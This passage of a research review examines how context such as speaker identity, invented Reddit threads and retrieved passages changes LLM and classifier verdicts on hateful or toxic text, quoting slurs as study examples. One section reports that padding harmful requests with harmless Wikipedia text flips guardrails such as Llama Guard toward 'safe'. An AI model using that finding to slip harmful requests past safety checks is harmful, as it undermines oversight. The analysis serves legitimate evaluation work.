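Telling the models the speaker's group reduced false alarms on in-group posts for GPT-3.5 and Mistral, but not for LLaMA 2. On out-group posts, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 then detected far more of the harmful speech, while Mistral detected less.

Despite the gains on out-group posts, there is little sign that telling GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 that an outsider had written a post helped them pick out the harmful ones. About 82% of the out-group posts were harmful, so flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.90, higher than any of the models achieved. With the statement about the author, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.83 and LLaMA 2 of 0.79, roughly what they would get by flagging posts at random. The statement made both models more likely to flag posts, which helped on this dataset because most of the posts were harmful.

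The worked explanations helped more with in-group posts. The table below shows how many harmless in-group posts each model flagged, estimated from the published precision and recall. The last column shows the recall we would expect if the model had only become more lenient, using the same bell-curve calculation as for the Balkan comments.

| Model | Harmless in-group posts flagged, post only | With group and explanations | Recall, post only | With group and explanations | Recall expected from leniency alone |
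|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70% | 21% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Mistral | 38% | 11% | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 kept much more of their recall than leniency alone would predict, so the explanations seem to have improved their judgement. Mistral only became more lenient. But the explanations also lowered GPT-3.5's recall on out-group posts from 0.80 to 0.53.

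Dorn and colleagues instead emphasise that no model had an F1 above 0.24, under any prompt, on 464 posts whose wording made it clear that an in-group member wrote them. One such post says "some of us are actually really dumb". They conclude that the models failed to use these clues. But the recall figures for these posts are all multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful. With so few, F1 is low even for a fairly good model. A model that found 11 of the 15 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other posts would score 0.46.

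The false-positive rates suggest the models used the clues to some extent. With the post-only prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 59% of the harmless posts in this clearly in-group set, compared with 81% of all harmless in-group posts. The corresponding rates were about 45% and 70% for LLaMA 2, and about 28% and 38% for Mistral. GPT-3.5 still did terribly, flagging more than half of a community's harmless posts, but this isn't evidence that it ignored who was speaking.

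Two of the paper's other figures don't fit its results. Its conclusion says that F1 fell by an average of 19.8% when the models were told that the author was an in-group member, but in the results, F1 on in-group posts rose by about 0.09 for GPT-3.5 and hardly changed for the other two models. The paper gives GPT-3.5 an F1 of 0.23 on the clearly in-group posts with explanations, but the precision and recall printed beside it imply about 0.18.

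A further analysis found that context about the author helped because the models had relied heavily on the particular slur, and the context gave them other information to use. The choice of slur accounted for at most 5% of the variation in the raters' judgements, but for at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when it saw only the post. This second figure fell when the prompt stated the author's group, and fell again with the explanations.

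### Evidence from later models

*Policy Over Purpose* repeats the question with somewhat newer systems, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Its 300 posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, for which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the affected communities about the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. The models had to classify each use as reclaimed or derogatory, given either a plain prompt or a longer one with definitions of both terms and an instruction to assume an in-group author.

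The longer prompt improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3.1. It added both the author's identity and the definitions, so either could have caused these changes. The comparison also favours the longer prompt, because the raters who supplied the gold labels were asked to assume an in-group author, and the plain prompt didn't mention one.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would give an accuracy of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74. In the audit, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model exceeded that accuracy, and only with the longer prompt.

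A much larger test comes from a competition described in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) collected 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English containing terms related to LGBTQ+ people. Teams first decided from the text alone whether each term was reclaimed. For Italian and Spanish, they could then try again with the author's profile biography.

The biographies mostly didn't help. Of the 24 systems that can be compared with and without them, 15 did worse with them and nine did better. The largest gain in macro-F1 was 0.034 and the largest loss was 0.155. One system used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, along with a database of reclaimed terms. With biographies, its score rose from 0.790 to 0.803 in Italian and fell from 0.712 to 0.701 in Spanish.

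This result is better evidence about biographies than about identity. The biography of one author, who wrote in Spanish about waking up "más marica" (roughly, "more of a fag") than on other days, gave only a profession, architect, and a town in Colombia. Several teams blamed such generic biographies for adding noise. At least in Italian, biographies could also add little because the word alone often indicated whether its use was reclaimed. Of 456 Italian uses of "trans", 451 were not reclaimed, while all eight uses of "lella", a slur for lesbians, were. Because "trans" is usually neutral, "not reclaimed" in this competition doesn't mean harmful.

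If a biography doesn't state the author's identity, a model can try to infer it. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 read each tweet and biography and judged whether they suggested that the author belonged to, or stood in solidarity with, the LGBTQ+ community. Tedeschini and Fasulo trained one small model to reproduce these guesses and another to recognise reclaimed slurs. They then combined the two models' vectors:

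h = g ⊙ h(text) + (1 − g) ⊙ h(user)

Here h(text) comes from the slur model, h(user) comes from the identity model, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. For each post, the system computes g, a vector of weights between 0 and 1. When the weights are close to 1, the system relies mainly on the slur model.

The combined system averaged a macro-F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier that read the same tweet and biography. Neither difference was significant. On the official Italian test, the combined system scored 0.856, below the organisers' simple baseline of 0.898.

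The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because DeepSeek based its guesses on the same tweet and biography that the classifier could already read. The guesses therefore contained no new facts about the author. They may also have been circular, since a reclaimed slur in the tweet is a reason to guess that the author is queer.

Some evidence suggests that more recent models respond strongly when a prompt states the speaker's identity, though it concerns refusals rather than the detection of harmful speech. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) measured how often models refuse requests for jokes about a group. DeepSeek refused jokes about able-bodied people 30 percentage points less often when the request said the speaker was blind. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the request said the speaker was straight.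 Grok's refusal rate hardly changed in these cases. If models behave the same way in moderation, stating the speaker's identity could change their verdicts considerably, and by different amounts for different models.

### Relationships, recipients and personas

A speaker's relationship to the listener matters as well as their group membership. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, studied messages that Chinese people aged 13 to 21 found toxic but adults did not. They report that the young people were more tolerant of remarks from friends than from strangers, but tended to consider a remark a greater risk if they found it toxic and it came from a family member.

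Li and colleagues then gave five models details such as the recipient's age and gender and whether the message came from family, a friend or a stranger. Accuracy in recognising these messages rose for all five, by between 0.9 points for GLM-4 and 11.8 points for Qwen2.5, but the best result was still only about 68%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The details also led some models to overrate the risk. GLM-4 rated 275 medium-risk messages as high-risk, up from 175 without the details.

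It's hard to say how much the relationship contributed, because the prompt added several details at once. The data also can't reliably show how tolerant young people are of their friends. All the harmless examples came from public datasets, and Li and colleagues treated every message in those datasets as coming from a stranger. Messages from friends and family came only from toxic content the young people submitted.

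The prompt in this study describes the person who receives the message as well as the one who sends it. Other experiments describe the judge. These are easy to confuse, since all of them put an identity into the prompt, but they ask the model different things:

| Whose identity the prompt gives | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| The author's | Whether the message is harmful coming from this person |
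| The recipient's | Whether the message is harmful to this person |
| A human rater's | How this rater is likely to label the message |
| The model's own assigned persona | How someone with this identity would judge the message |

*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) uses the third kind of prompt, which gives the model a rater's background and asks for that rater's likely label. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) uses the fourth, which has a model judge hate against Muslims once as a Muslim and once as a Catholic. Neither prompt includes information about who wrote the message.

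Giving a model a persona can change its verdict even when the persona has nothing to do with the message. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned models different personality types and found that their hate speech verdicts varied. The message and its author stayed the same, so the personas can't have supplied any missing facts. Personas may help show where people are likely to disagree, but if a persona changes a model's verdict, that isn't evidence that knowing the speaker's background helps.

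### Objections to using identity

A platform usually doesn't know which groups its users belong to. It could ask the model for two verdicts on each post, one assuming an in-group author and one assuming an out-group author. The author's identity matters only if the verdicts differ, and those posts can go to a human moderator, as *Policy Over Purpose* recommends for language that depends on who is speaking. This could avoid a lot of unnecessary profiling. Chance and colleagues found that when raters considered a post derogatory, the author's supposed group made little difference to whether they wanted it reported, although the sample was too small for statistical significance.

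Some posts need a different kind of context. Perspective gave a high identity-attack score to "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity", which is about cigarettes. Judging it requires knowledge of British slang, and the author's sexuality is irrelevant.

Even a stated identity may be false. Anyone can put a rainbow flag in a profile, and a harasser would have a good reason to do so if it made the model more lenient. Dorn and colleagues' experiment suggests that a false identity would change models' judgments. All their templates came from users with non-binary pronouns, so the outsiders in the prompts were invented, yet GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 judged the text much more severely when the prompt mentioned an outsider. An account's history would be harder to fake than a line in a profile, but checking it means collecting more information about the user.

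That strengthens the privacy objection. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve detection because it supports surveillance. One person they interviewed said that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because the word "trans" appeared in their biography. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of privacy, consent and misclassification, and say that they used the inferred identities only to train their system. But their method produces a model that predicts whether someone appears to be affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. If misused, that model could do far more harm than wrongly deleting a post.

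Using only what people choose to disclose for this purpose would be more defensible, though it would help only those who feel safe disclosing it. Relationships may be a better source of context. A platform already has records of whether two accounts follow each other or have talked for years, and these can help a model recognise friendly use of a slur without a record of anyone's sexuality or race.

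Another difficulty is that members of the same group disagree. Chance and colleagues had 21 people judge slurs reclaimed by their own communities. When the raters assumed that the author belonged to the group, their agreement on whether to report a post, measured on the same scale as kappa, was only between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs. Dorn and colleagues' raters agreed far more (0.80 for in-group authors), probably in part because they had a detailed definition to apply, whereas Chance and colleagues asked what each person would want a moderation system to do.

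People also disagree about who belongs to the in-group. One trans interviewee saw the f-word as reclaimed by gay men, and so considered themselves part of the out-group for that word. A prompt with the line "the author is LGBTQ+" would put this person in the in-group.

Such disagreement limits how well any model can score against a majority label, but authorship still matters. For each slur, Chance and colleagues measured the average gap between Perspective's identity-attack score and the share of raters who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 when the raters supposed a Black author and 0.14 when they supposed someone else. Perspective scored these posts much as the raters would have if outsiders had written them all. Although the raters often disagreed with each other, their answers changed greatly with the supposed author. This pattern didn't hold for two other slurs,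 so a rule that suits one slur may be wrong for another. For the f-word, the two gaps were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word, Perspective was slightly closer to the judgements for in-group authors.

The most serious risk is that a model will excuse real abuse because of the speaker's stated identity. People do use slurs to demean members of their own group, and a model that treats membership as permission will miss this. Mistral's recall on harmful in-group posts fell from 0.65 to 0.28 when the prompt included the speaker's group and explanations. *Policy Over Purpose* found a similar effect after adding a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. For posts containing the n-word, the model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones.

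LLaMA 2's results show that this isn't inevitable. Given the group and explanations, it flagged less than a third as many harmless in-group posts as before and still caught 78% of the harmful ones. Unlike the bare statement "an ingroup member wrote this", four solved examples can show a model the difference between a trans person recounting an insult and one insulting somebody else. If a platform uses identity at all, it should probably treat it as a reason to look again at how the slur is used, and test the prompt on abuse between members of the same group before relying on it.

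## Experiments with invented or unrelated context

A real post appears in one conversation, so real data can't show how a model would have judged the same words in another. To test this, researchers invent other conversations around the same message. Because only the surrounding text changes, any change in the model's verdict must come from that text or from the model's ordinary variation between runs. The verdict may need to change if the new text alters what the message means, but it should stay the same if the new text is unrelated to the message.

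### One post in two threads

Suvarna and colleagues used this design to build *ModelCitizens*, a dataset of posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They took 2,520 posts from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and used Toxigen's own scores to balance toxic and harmless posts. GPT-4o then wrote two Reddit threads around each post, one hostile and one benign, each with a title, an opening text and at least one reply. Members of the targeted groups checked whether the threads were realistic, and 4,302 (about 85%) passed.

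The instructions to GPT-4o use the comment "Immigrants are taking all our jobs" as an example. In the hostile thread, the opening text complains that Americans no longer work on job sites, and the reply begins "Exactly." In the benign thread, the title blames corporations, the opening text calls the argument "a huge oversimplification", and the reply begins "That's a myth." The comment must be identical in both threads so that only the context differs, but a benign thread may then fail to make the comment benign. GPT-4o was allowed to present the statement as a quotation or a common misconception, but in this example the commenter asserts it and someone else corrects them, so raters could reasonably call it harmful in both threads.

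Six people rated each item from 1 to 5. Three belonged to the group the item mentions and three did not. Scores above 3 counted as toxic. The share of posts rated toxic was 40.0% both alone and in a thread. This average could hide an effect of context, because most posts had both a hostile and a benign thread, and opposite effects could cancel out.

The threads' effect on agreement between in-group and out-group raters depended on which group a post was about. Over the whole dataset, the raters disagreed on 27.5% of items, usually because out-group raters saw harm where in-group raters saw none. On posts about Asian people, however, out-group raters more often missed harm that in-group raters saw. The threads reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people and increased it for the other six groups. On average, the increase came from out-group raters missing more of the harm that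 in-group raters saw. On posts about LGBTQ+ people they missed less of it, so the extra disagreement must have come from out-group raters seeing harm that in-group raters did not.

These results measure the gap between the two sets of raters, so they don't show which set changed its judgement. More missed harm could mean that the threads made outsiders more lenient or the in-group more severe. Either way, a study that recruits only outsiders could reach a different conclusion about context from one that recruits the people the posts are about.

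### Whether the threads hurt the models

Suvarna and colleagues tested ten existing models, using in-group labels as gold labels. They also trained new models on their data, including LlamaCitizen, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The test set has 669 items, only some of which have a thread. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes 63% of test items have a thread, as in the whole dataset.

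| Model | Accuracy, whole test set | Accuracy, items with a thread | Accuracy, posts alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 64.2% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.2% | 77% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64.3% | 59.2% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.5% | 62.0% | 80% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 61.1% | 68% |
| Perspective | 58.6% | 57.3% | 61% |
| LlamaCitizen | 75.2% | 74.5% | 76% |

The paper concludes only that toxicity in context is harder to detect, and the data don't support the stronger conclusion that context made the models worse. The published figures understate the gap between posts alone and posts in threads, because the whole test set includes the items with threads. For GPT-4o, the gap is probably about ten points, not four.

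The main problem is that the gold labels change along with the model's input, which the opening section identified as an unreliable comparison. Suppose a model ignores the thread and repeats the verdict it gave on the post alone. If its accuracy on posts alone is *a*, and raters reverse a share *r* of their labels in context regardless of whether the model was right, its new accuracy is

*a* − *r*(2*a* − 1)

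When *a* is 0.74, an *r* of about 0.21 is enough to lower the score to 0.64. Roughly the same share of Reddit comments switched between hateful and not hateful in Yu and colleagues' data, and threads written to be hostile or benign could easily switch as many. GPT-4o's score could therefore have fallen ten points even if no thread misled it.

The opposite explanation is that the models gave the thread too much weight and flagged posts because the text around them was hostile. This was a particular risk for Perspective and OpenAI Moderation, which received the opening text, the post and the reply as one text, with nothing marking which part to judge. The raters had scored only the post. The two tools could therefore rate a calm post as toxic because of somebody else's reply, or rate a hostile post too low because the rest of the thread was friendly.

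Joining the texts can't explain the general pattern, though. The other models received the three parts under separate labels, and most of them seem to have lost more accuracy than the two tools did. The tools also missed toxic items far more often than they flagged harmless ones. If 40% of the test items are toxic, Perspective's accuracy and its F1 of 0.21 imply that it caught about 36 of 268 toxic items and wrongly flagged about 45 harmless ones. A program that flagged nothing would have been right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Perspective.

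Real conversations also provide some evidence against the hostile-neighbour explanation. In Yue and Vance's audit of news comments, the link between toxic parent comments and toxic replies was weaker in all seven models' output once the models saw the parent comment.

The threads are another limitation. GPT-4o wrote them on instruction, so they are probably more uniformly hostile or friendly than real ones. They also include a reply to the post, which a live filter wouldn't have. A reply such as "That's a myth" shows how someone interpreted the post, so it should, if anything, make the post easier to judge.

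LlamaCitizen lost very little accuracy on the items with threads. Training raised the model's accuracy on these items by 15 points but, by the same estimate, by only about three on posts alone, so most of what it learned was specific to the threads. It may have learned how members of the targeted groups read a conversation, or how to recognise GPT-4o's two styles of thread. On Yu and colleagues' real Reddit comments, training raised F1 by only about four points, from 0.497 to 0.538. F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but the smaller gain suggests that part of the improvement won't carry over to real conversations.

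The choice of training labels made less difference. Accuracy was 72.3% after training on out-group labels and 74.9% after training on a majority vote of both groups. Training on in-group labels raised accuracy by only 0.3 points over the majority vote, or two items out of 669, even though accuracy was measured against in-group labels.

### A comparison that would settle the question

*ModelCitizens* already contains most of the material for a better test. A model would judge each post alone, in its hostile thread and in its benign thread, and researchers would compare its verdicts post by post with the labels people gave under the same conditions. They would measure how often the model's verdict changed in the same direction when the human label changed, and how often it changed when the human label stayed the same. A high first rate and a low second rate would show that the model uses the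 conversation without being misled by it.

Three further runs would help explain the results. Removing the reply would show how well the model does with only the text available to a live filter. Running the prompt without a thread again would measure how much the verdicts vary between identical runs. When Yue and Vance relabelled a sample of comments with Claude Haiku, 2.4% of its verdicts changed. Replacing the thread with unrelated text of the same length would separate the effect of the thread's content from the effect of a longer prompt. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends this control for studies that add solved examples to a prompt, where the two effects are just as easy to confuse.

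*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for a related task, deciding whether a chatbot can safely answer a request. The researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe situation for each request, and the situation significantly changed people's judgements. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, about 21 people judged each of the 450 requests in each situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority judgement on 89% of the 900 pairs of request and situation, and GPT-4o on 78%.

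The commercial models disagreed with people mainly in the safe situations, presumably because they gave too little weight to the context that excused a suspicious-looking request and still treated it as unsafe. But all 900 items include a situation, so the agreement figures don't show whether the models would have done better or worse without one.

### Harmless text that should not matter

The clearest way to test whether extra text disturbs a model is to add text that doesn't change the right answer. Chatbot companies often screen requests and answers with a guardrail, a separate safety classifier. Many chatbots add retrieved documents to the user's request, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guardrail's verdict.

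The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and the two GPT-OSS models as guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests and 1,569 safe ones. Each guardrail judged every request alone and then with the five Wikipedia passages that best matched the request's wording. The guardrails also judged chatbots' answers with and without the passages in the request.

| What the guardrail judged | Verdicts that changed | Changes from right to wrong |
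|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | 72% |
| Safe requests | about 14% | 33% |
| Answers to harmful requests | 8.4% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

With the passages added, between 3% and 24% of each model's verdicts on the harmful requests changed. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about nine in ten of its changes were from right to wrong, so it would let through about 19 more of every 100 harmful requests.

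When a guardrail's verdict changes from right to wrong on a harmful request, or from wrong to right on a safe one, it changes to "safe". About 70% of the changes in both sets were therefore to "safe". She et al. suggest that guardrails associate neutral, informative text with safe content, which would mean that the passages made the guardrails more lenient.

Random changes could produce the same pattern if the guardrails were mostly right about the harmful requests and mostly wrong about the safe ones. This is possible because the safe requests came from collections designed to provoke false alarms.

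The verdicts on answers drifted much less. The researchers checked 200 changed verdicts by hand, including 50 on answers to safe requests. Of the 200, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", but 63.5% went from right to wrong, so the passages mostly added errors, in both directions.

It probably matters that the guardrail had to judge the passages and the request together, as one user message. The request came last, so a single line followed at least 5,000 characters of encyclopedia text. Perspective similarly had to judge a post and its thread as a single text. But length alone doesn't explain the result, since adding one passage caused most of the changes and adding more caused few others.

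The relevance of the added passages had a modest effect. On harmful requests, random Wikipedia passages changed fewer verdicts than matching ones for three of the five guardrails, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. On answers, the share of verdicts that changed was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower with random passages for four of the five guardrails. Text on the same subject may be harder for a model to ignore than unrelated text. This is a concern for prompts that add background information, and it fits Crescenzi and colleagues' finding that passages from books on misogyny caused a model to miss more misogynistic posts.

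When told to ignore the documents, all five guardrails changed fewer verdicts on answers, and three changed fewer on requests. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were from right to wrong. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B by only about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on answers. The instruction to "rate the reply only", which many prompts with conversational context include, may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

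Even the style of the judged text can affect a classifier's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote chatbot answers in different styles. The changes had almost no effect on human judgements, but rewriting the answers as stories raised one safety classifier's miss rate on harmful answers by 24 percentage points and that of Google's ShieldGemma by 20. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of every classifier tested. A small effect of added context could therefore come partly from a change in how the prompt looks.

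*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that seems to contradict She and colleagues. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on requests to chatbots. One set contained 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024. Each model judged a request alone, with a short explanation of the unfamiliar term, and with an explanation for a different request. The correct explanations raised F1 by an average of 0.06. The wrong ones caused no notable drop, and Alloula and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to irrelevant context.

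The two results are more compatible than they look, because F1 can stay stable while many verdicts change. On a second set of 779 requests in four languages, the models kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the items when they received an explanation, relevant or not. The share that changed could therefore still exceed the 10.9% that She and colleagues consider a serious weakness. The added text was also much shorter, a sentence or a few instead of five long passages, and it came after the request instead of inside it.

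In Alloula and colleagues' tests, the models that changed their verdicts most often when given useful explanations also tended to change them most often when given irrelevant ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron safety classifier changed its verdicts the most in every experiment. A platform that picks a model because it responds to context may therefore get one that also responds to irrelevant text, unless it tests for both.

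## A large audit of model labels in news comment threads

In October 2026, Yue and Vance audited real threads rather than invented ones, in which the researcher decides what surrounds a message. The audit covered more than a million comments and two current Claude models. They examined how many errors the models made and where in a conversation those errors fell.

Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 prompted the audit. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, offers users no direct help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Much of what researchers believe about hostile conversations comes from its scores, including the belief that toxicity rises as a discussion gets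 longer and deeper.

Unlike Perspective, which scores each comment by itself, a language model can also read the parent, which ought to make it the better instrument.

### The comments, raters and models

The audit covers 1,251,487 comments from 270,967 reply threads on news sites. Its main labels come from raters who did not see the parent comment and who called 7.6% of the comments toxic. The audit also has in-context labels from Xenos and colleagues for 9,903 of the replies.

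Claude Haiku 5.5 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled every comment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four other open models (Gemma 3 27B, OLMo-2 7B, Granite 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) labelled a sample of 60,668 comments. Every model judged each reply once alone and once with its parent comment.

The Claude models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Every comment they called toxic counted as flagged, and they flagged far more comments than the raters did. For the open models, Yue and Vance usually set the threshold so that each model flagged as many comments as the raters did.

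### The bias towards "you"

When Haiku judges comments on their own, it flags many harmless ones because they address somebody. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table shows how often each judge flagged comments that the raters considered harmless, by the number of second-person words ("you", "your" and so on) in the comment. The classifier Detoxify stands in for Perspective.

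| Judge | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The pattern holds among comments of similar length, and also among those in which no rater found anything wrong, so it doesn't arise only because comments that say "you" a lot are longer or ruder. To test the effect of the word itself, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies at least two levels down a thread. Haiku's flag rate on these replies fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies at that depth raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

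Some of these "false" flags are probably fair. No rater objected to "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", but most people would call it an insult. Rewriting it with "they" arguably makes it less insulting, though nobody checked how human raters would judge the rewritten comments. The recommended article is harder to explain this way.

The bias matters for research because people address each other more as a thread goes on. Among harmless comments, 23% of those at the start of a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A model that over-flags "you" will therefore make conversations seem to turn toxic as they deepen. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the raters' labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Detoxify shows almost no change with depth, so researchers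 who replace Perspective with Haiku could find an escalation that would not appear in labels from people or the older kind of classifier.

### What showing the parent does

Including the parent comment seems like the obvious remedy, because a model that can identify whom a reply addresses should treat "you" as an ordinary part of answering someone.

Including the parent comment made Haiku worse. The difference between the model's slope and the raters' slope, which the paper calls the false rise, grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level among replies. Sonnet's false rise hardly changed (1.41 to 1.42). Qwen had almost no false rise when given comments alone, but had one of 0.72 points among replies when also given their parents.

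The appendices also show how the parent comment changed the Claude models' verdicts overall. The figures marked "about" are estimates from the published flag rates and kappas.

| Replies only | Haiku, reply alone | Haiku, with parent | Sonnet, reply alone | Sonnet, with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 22.4% | 30.9% | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| Recall | about 66% | 72.0% | about 76% | 75.0% |
| False-positive rate | about 19% | 27.5% | about 24% | 26.4% |
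| Agreement with raters (kappa) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

For every 1,000 replies, seeing the parent comment led Haiku to catch four or five more toxic ones and flag about 80 more harmless ones. The bell-curve calculation used for the Balkan comments suggests that lowering the threshold alone would have raised Haiku's recall to about 76% with the same increase in harmless replies flagged. Haiku therefore became stricter and slightly worse at telling toxic replies from harmless ones, at least by these labels. Sonnet flagged more harmless replies without catching more toxic ones.

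Among the open models, kappa fell by 0.06 for Qwen, OLMo-2 and Granite and barely changed for Gemma and Llama. These comparisons are rougher because the figures without the parent cover all comments, while those with it cover only replies. The stable scores of Gemma and Llama also depend partly on resetting the threshold after adding the parent. Without a reset, the Qwen threshold that flagged about 7.5% of comments shown alone flagged 21.9% of replies shown with their parents.

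All these scores use labels from raters who never saw the parent comment, so a model could lose agreement by interpreting a reply more accurately than they did. That is unlikely to explain Haiku's loss of agreement, because raters who saw the parent called only 1.2% of the relabelled replies toxic, while Haiku, also shown the parent, flagged 30.4%. At least 96% of Haiku's flags were therefore wrong by these raters' labels. Its false rise is also larger when measured against their labels, at 2.05 points per level.

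### Where the false rise comes from

A model can make many mistakes and still get a trend right, provided the mistakes are spread evenly. Yue and Vance prove an identity that separates harmless errors of this kind from the ones that create a trend. If L is the slope under the raters' labels, R the model's recall and F its false-positive rate, then

false rise = (R − F − 1) × L + S(false positives) + S(true positives)

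The first term is the effect of evenly spread errors, which would pull the slope towards zero. The other two terms measure whether false and true positives become more common with depth. When Haiku is shown the parent comment, R is 0.72, F is 0.275 and L among replies is −0.10, so the first term is −0.555 × −0.10, or about 0.06. The false positives contribute 1.48 and the true positives 0.05, for a total of 1.59. Nearly all of the false rise therefore comes from Haiku flagging harmless replies more often the deeper they are in the thread.

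When comments appear alone, the word "you" explains most of this, since rewriting every "you" in the sample removed 67% of Haiku's false rise. With the parent comment shown, Yue and Vance rewrote both comments in each pair where either one addressed someone, and this removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise and 48% of Sonnet's. In exchanges where both people say "you", Haiku wrongly flagged 36% of harmless replies at the first level and 50% at the fifth or deeper. The rewriting lowered these rates only to 30% and 41%.

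So something else in back-and-forth exchanges affects Haiku's labels, and the audit doesn't identify it. It could plausibly be disagreement. Two people who keep answering each other are often arguing, and the parent comment shows the argument even when the reply is polite. Testing this would require comparing harmless replies that agree with the parent comment to harmless replies that don't.

### The reply risk ratio

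The audit also measures whether toxic comments draw toxic replies. The reply risk ratio is the share of replies to toxic comments that are toxic, divided by the share of replies to civil comments that are toxic.

Suppose 100 replies answer toxic comments and 20 of them (20%) are toxic, while another 900 answer civil comments and 72 of them (8%) are toxic. The ratio is 20/8 = 2.5, so a reply is two and a half times as likely to be toxic when its parent is toxic. A ratio of 1 would mean that the parent's toxicity makes no difference. A model's ratio comes from the same calculation, with the model's flags in place of the raters' labels.

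On the relabelled replies, showing the parent had these effects:

| Labels from | Parent not shown | Parent shown |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Haiku | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Qwen | 1.70 | 0.98 |
| Gemma | 1.67 | 1.28 |

Yue and Vance conclude that context moves raters and models in opposite directions. The evidence about the models is good, since all seven models' ratios also fell in the main corpus and its sample.

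The rise for raters is much less certain. A toxic share of 1.2% means only about 119 toxic replies. If 7.6% of the parents were toxic, as in the whole corpus, a ratio of 3.36 would be based on roughly 26 toxic replies to toxic comments. By a rough calculation, the true ratio could then be anywhere from 2.2 to 5.2, which includes the 2.48 found without the parent.

The rise may also reflect a stricter standard for "toxic" rather than context, since the ratio tends to go up whenever the standard gets stricter. When Yue and Vance required 80% of a comment's raters to call it toxic instead of half, the share of toxic comments in the main corpus fell from 7.6% to 1.6% and the ratio rose from 2.39 to 3.72, although none of those raters had seen a parent. The raters who saw the parent were even stricter, so a ratio above 3 is about what one would expect from them even without any effect of context.

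The same reasoning explains some of Haiku's fall, since Haiku flags more replies when it is shown the parent, and flagging more tends to weaken the measured link. If we count only the comments with the most toxic votes as toxic, taking as many as Haiku flags without the parent, the raters' own ratio drops from 2.39 to 1.60. But flagging more can't be the whole explanation, because the open models' ratios also fell in the sample, where their thresholds kept their flag rates close to the raters'.

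### The contrast effect

Part of the fall comes from how the models treat toxic replies to toxic comments. These are the shares of toxic replies that each model flagged, with "toxic" defined by the raters who saw no parent:

| Model and prompt | Replies to toxic comments | Replies to civil comments |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, reply alone | 68% | 65% |
| Haiku, with parent | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen, with parent | 17% | 27% |

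When shown the parent comment, both models catch a smaller share of toxic replies to toxic comments than of toxic replies to civil ones. Yue and Vance call this a contrast, in which a hostile comment seems milder next to another hostile comment. Haiku's gap appears because seeing the parent made it stricter on toxic replies to civil comments, while it treated toxic replies to toxic comments about the same as before.

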